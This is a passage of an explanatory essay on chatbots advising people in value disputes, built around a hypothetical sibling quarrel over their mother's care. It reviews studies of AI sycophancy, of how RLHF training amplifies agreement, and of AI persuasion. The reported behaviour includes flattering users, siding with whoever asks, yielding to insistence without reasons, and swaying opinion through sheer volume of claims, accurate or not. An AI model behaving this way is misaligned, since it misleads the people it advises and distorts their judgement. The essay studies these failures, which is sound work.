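The survey experiments give reason to doubt the first requirement, since post-trained models exaggerate the differences between groups, and Flechtner's experiments give reason to doubt the second. The health service could still ask a model to estimate public opinion before designing a survey, as long as it then carries out the survey. Even the lowest average error in the experiment by Grief-Albert and colleagues, 14 percentage points, could make a 60 to 40 majority look like a minority. Ana and Ben have even less reason to use a model in place of their mother, because they can ask her.

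A model can help people deliberate without representing anyone. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* distinguishes simulating a population from raising arguments. If a chatbot mentions that people in care homes sometimes lose touch with their neighbours, Ana can judge whether that matters for her mother, however many people would have thought of it. Flechtner accepts such uses, including summarising information, translating and prompting people to consider something they had overlooked, because people still do the reasoning. The Habermas Machine depends more on representing people's views accurately, because it predicts how participants will rank its statements, but they can reject a statement that misrepresents them.

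Help of this kind won't necessarily make a group decide better. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study with 879 participants, groups of three discussed by text how to divide real money between charities, some with a language model as facilitator. Across two experiments comparing several models and facilitation styles, the facilitators did not significantly bring the groups closer together. Dividing a donation matters much less than deciding where a parent will live, so the result may not carry over to families. A developer who wants to offer Ana and Ben a mediator would still need to test it on people making a decision as serious as theirs.

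## How AI advice affects people in a dispute

A mediator would hear from both Ana and Ben, but a chatbot usually gets only one side's account. Ana might write that her brother, who visits once a month, wants to leave their mother in a house where she has a 30% chance of a serious fall this year. Ben might write that his sister wants to put their mother in a care home against her will. Neither account is false. The chatbot could tell Ana she is right to put safety first and Ben he is right to respect their mother's wishes, and both would then be less willing to compromise.

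This looks like sycophancy, but it is hard to say why. If a user claims that Nice is the capital of France, a sycophantic chatbot agrees even though the claim is false. Nobody has established that Ana's view is false, and a chatbot might agree with her because her argument is good. The chatbot is being sycophantic if it agrees because Ana is the one asking, and would have given Ben the opposite answer on the same facts.

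Agreement can also be indirect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social sycophancy" for replies that affirm users' actions, perspectives or self-image, regardless of what the users explicitly claim. For example, if Ana writes that she thinks she was wrong to shout at Ben, and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, it contradicts her but still tells her what she would like to hear.

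A single reply doesn't reveal why a model agreed, so researchers look for patterns across many replies.

### Agreement compared with human advisers

To test whether AI models side with users more often than people do, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice that a columnist or Reddit user had already answered. The human replies endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, the models' rate is 48% higher on average, which could mean about 58% (a relative increase) or 87% (an increase in percentage points). The rate counts only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action, which for a typical model was 885 of the 3,027, but the researchers found the same pattern when they counted the other replies in different ways.

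The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the writer was 0% by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. This is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it seems, because a model answering at random would have sided with the writer half the time. Adding posts where the forum had supported the writer would help show whether the models favour the user or just judge quarrels badly.

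The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. A close friend would probably side with Ana more often than strangers on Reddit would. Shaoshuai Meng raised questions about the findings in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Cheng and colleagues accept in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that any single human baseline is imperfect and that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI system to play, such as adviser, editor or assistant. Even a good baseline is an average, so it cannot show whether a particular reply to Ana was sycophantic.

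### The same quarrel from each side

Another test keeps the facts the same and changes only who is asking. If Ana asks a chatbot about the dispute, and Ben then asks it in a separate conversation, the chatbot could respond in four ways.

| Advice to Ana | Advice to Ben | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Move her | Let her stay | It agrees with whoever asks |
| Move her | Move her | It favours moving |
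| Let her stay | Let her stay | It favours staying |
| Let her stay | Move her | It contradicts whoever asks |

This test resembles the paired prompts that developers use to check for political balance. It suits value disputes because it doesn't require a correct answer or a human baseline. But the two accounts have to contain the same facts, and real accounts rarely do. If Ana doesn't mention that her mother asked to stay, and Ben doesn't mention the risk of a fall, a chatbot could reasonably advise them differently.

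A chatbot can pass the test without giving good advice. One that told everyone to move their parents into care would pass, and so would one that always told both sides they had a point.

### Giving way under pressure

A chatbot can also be sycophantic by changing its answer when the user insists without giving a new reason. Suppose it has told Ana that her mother's request deserves a lot of weight, and she replies, "You're being naive. Just tell me to move her." If it then recommends the move, it is responding to her annoyance.

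Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, tested two models on scripted conversations. In the first message, the user asked for guidance and stated a view. In the second, the user insisted or complained without adding evidence or argument. The researchers wrote 198 scripts on subjects such as health, money and personal relationships. They ran all of them on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 on GPT-4o, and three independent annotators judged the replies.

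By "pluralistic repair" the researchers mean keeping a disagreement visible and changing position only for a reason. They score the model's second reply as

scope × tension × basis.

Scope is 1 if the reply makes clear that the view it expresses is partial, and tension is 1 if the reply names an opposing view or contrary evidence; each is 0 otherwise. Basis is 1 if the model justifies keeping its position or changes it for a new reason, 0.5 if it has some new reason but mainly yields to pressure, and 0 if it simply gives in. If a reply fails on any of the three, its overall score is 0.

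| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes of position made for a new reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Scores were lowest on personal relationships and work. They were highest on disputed factual questions, where a model could sometimes point to evidence.

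The study is small, and some of its figures are hard to interpret. Only a third of the scripts (66 of 198) contained a claim that the researchers classed as contested. In another third, the claim was broadly correct, so moving towards the user may have improved the answer. Annotators also had to record any change with an unclear basis as giving in, which probably understates the share of well-founded changes, although the paper suggests the reverse.

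The reported average score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also puzzling. Only 11.6% of its second replies passed on scope, and the rest must score 0, so the average over all 198 conversations could not exceed 0.116. A score of 0.21 is possible only if the researchers left many conversations out of the average or calculated it differently.

A larger problem is that the user in these scripts never has a good reason for the chatbot to change its answer. The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that responds to reasons from one that never changes its answer. The test would be more informative if Ana's second message sometimes said that her mother no longer understands the risk, since a good chatbot should then reconsider. It can also be unclear what counts as a reason. If Ana writes that she could never forgive herself if her mother fell, she may be pressing for agreement or explaining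 what matters to her. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that annotators from different traditions could disagree about which changes are principled.

### What agreement does to the user

Cheng and colleagues also tested how agreeable replies affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a Reddit poster whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

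Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who received agreeable replies and those who received critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
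|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, the agreeable model made people about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones. Neither the style of the reply nor the label saying who had written it made a significant difference to these judgements, although people trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI.

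Participants also rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to return for advice on similar questions. Stanford University (2026), where most of the researchers work, reported that users could not tell when a model was being overly agreeable. The models seldom wrote that a user was "right" and instead used neutral, academic-sounding language. When one user said he had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the model replied that his behavior was unconventional and came from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

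The experiments had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show the gap between approval and disapproval, but not how much each contributed to it. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts discussed in the live chat, so the critical chatbot might have pushed Ben to apologise even if he had done nothing wrong. The live experiment shows that a chatbot's stance changes how people see their own quarrels, but not that the people it encouraged were mistaken. It also measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

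One exploratory finding was that the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This matters whoever is right. If Ana's chatbot never asks why Ben thinks their mother should stay, she will understand him no better after the conversation.

### How training amplifies agreement

If people prefer agreeable replies, training a model on their preferences may make it more agreeable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) favours high-scoring replies, so it makes agreement more common if agreement is already more common among those replies than among the rest.

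A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model has only two replies to Ana, one that agrees with her and one that doesn't, and starts by agreeing with probability p. If the agreeing reply's score is higher by d, and β again sets the penalty for drift, the ideal result of training is

new probability of agreeing = p × e^(d/β) / (p × e^(d/β) + 1 − p).

If 55% of raters prefer the agreeing reply, the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With p = 0.5 and β = 0.1, training then raises the probability of agreeing from 50% to about 88%, so a slight preference among raters produces a strong tendency in the model. If the model had agreed 1% of the time at first, the same training would raise this to only 7%. A model that consistently gives one answer is therefore harder to train into agreement than one that is split between answers, as a model may well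 be about Ana's mother.

Shapira and colleagues point out that raters can be biased towards agreement without favouring either side of a debate. They may prefer a reply that supports whoever is asking, whether Ana or Ben, perhaps because support seems kinder. A reward model can then learn to reward agreement even if its training data cover both sides equally. Raters may also reward replies that match their own opinions. The researchers therefore conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a request also rates the replies, as happens when a chatbot asks users for feedback.

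Their experiments used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that accepted the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On about 30% to 40% of prompts, the replies that accepted the mistake had the higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased agreement with the user's mistake on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Whether optimising for a reward model increases sycophancy therefore depends on which replies the model scores higher.

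The researchers propose lowering the score of any reply that agrees with a false claim, by just enough to stop training from increasing agreement. This is hard to apply to Ana's question because nobody knows that her view is false. Penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict her even when her argument is good. A developer could instead have the model answer both siblings on the same facts, and penalise it when its advice changes to suit whoever is asking.

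### Persuasion towards the model's own view

A chatbot that resists pressure could cause the opposite problem by persuading both Ana and Ben to accept its view. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in conversations about ten British policy questions. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers had instructed the models to persuade by providing information.

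The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further the models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

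The debaters had chosen the policies and prepared in advance, and they could win up to £1,000. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them reduced its lead but did not eliminate it. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims were generally more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell which claims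 were inaccurate.

This suggests that a chatbot could sway Ana even if it mentioned both sides. If it gave her ten facts about falls and two about loneliness in care homes, the difference in number alone might sway her, even if every fact was true.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for opinions on public policy, which people can revise at any time, but less so for a family that might sell the mother's house within a month of the conversation. People may also return to a chatbot many times, and Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

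The models in these experiments were trying to persuade, whereas Ana's chatbot would normally be trying to help her. She also knows her mother far better than most participants knew the policies, and the models' lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. But a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could tailor its arguments to her. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether personalised messages are more persuasive. One study found a significant advantage and another found only a small one.

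### Bringing in the other person

A chatbot that hears only from Ana can still ask her what Ben would say, and whether he would accept her account of the facts. It could help her write him a message that states his reasons fairly before giving hers. If both siblings agreed, it could take an account from each before advising either. The Habermas Machine brought strangers' views on public questions closer together, but AI facilitators did not bring views significantly closer when groups divided money between charities. Neither experiment involved a personal quarrel.

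A trial could randomly give some families a chatbot that advises each sibling separately, and other families one that asks each sibling to explain the other's reasons. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise, so asking the siblings which chatbot they liked would not be enough. Researchers could test whether Ana can state Ben's reasons in terms he accepts, and check months later whether the siblings are still sharing their mother's care.

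The findings have a practical consequence for each of the five views. A chatbot that reasons towards an answer should change it only when Ana offers a reason, and should keep its case short enough for her to check. One that reports the spread of opinion should give both siblings the same figures. Someone designing a fair procedure should require input from both Ana and Ben before any recommendation. A chatbot that sets out the sides without a verdict should tell Ana that it is not endorsing her position, because she may take a neutral reply as approval. Critics who doubt that AI systems understand value disputes have a further reason to distrust users' ratings, because a chatbot can earn good ratings by agreeing with them.
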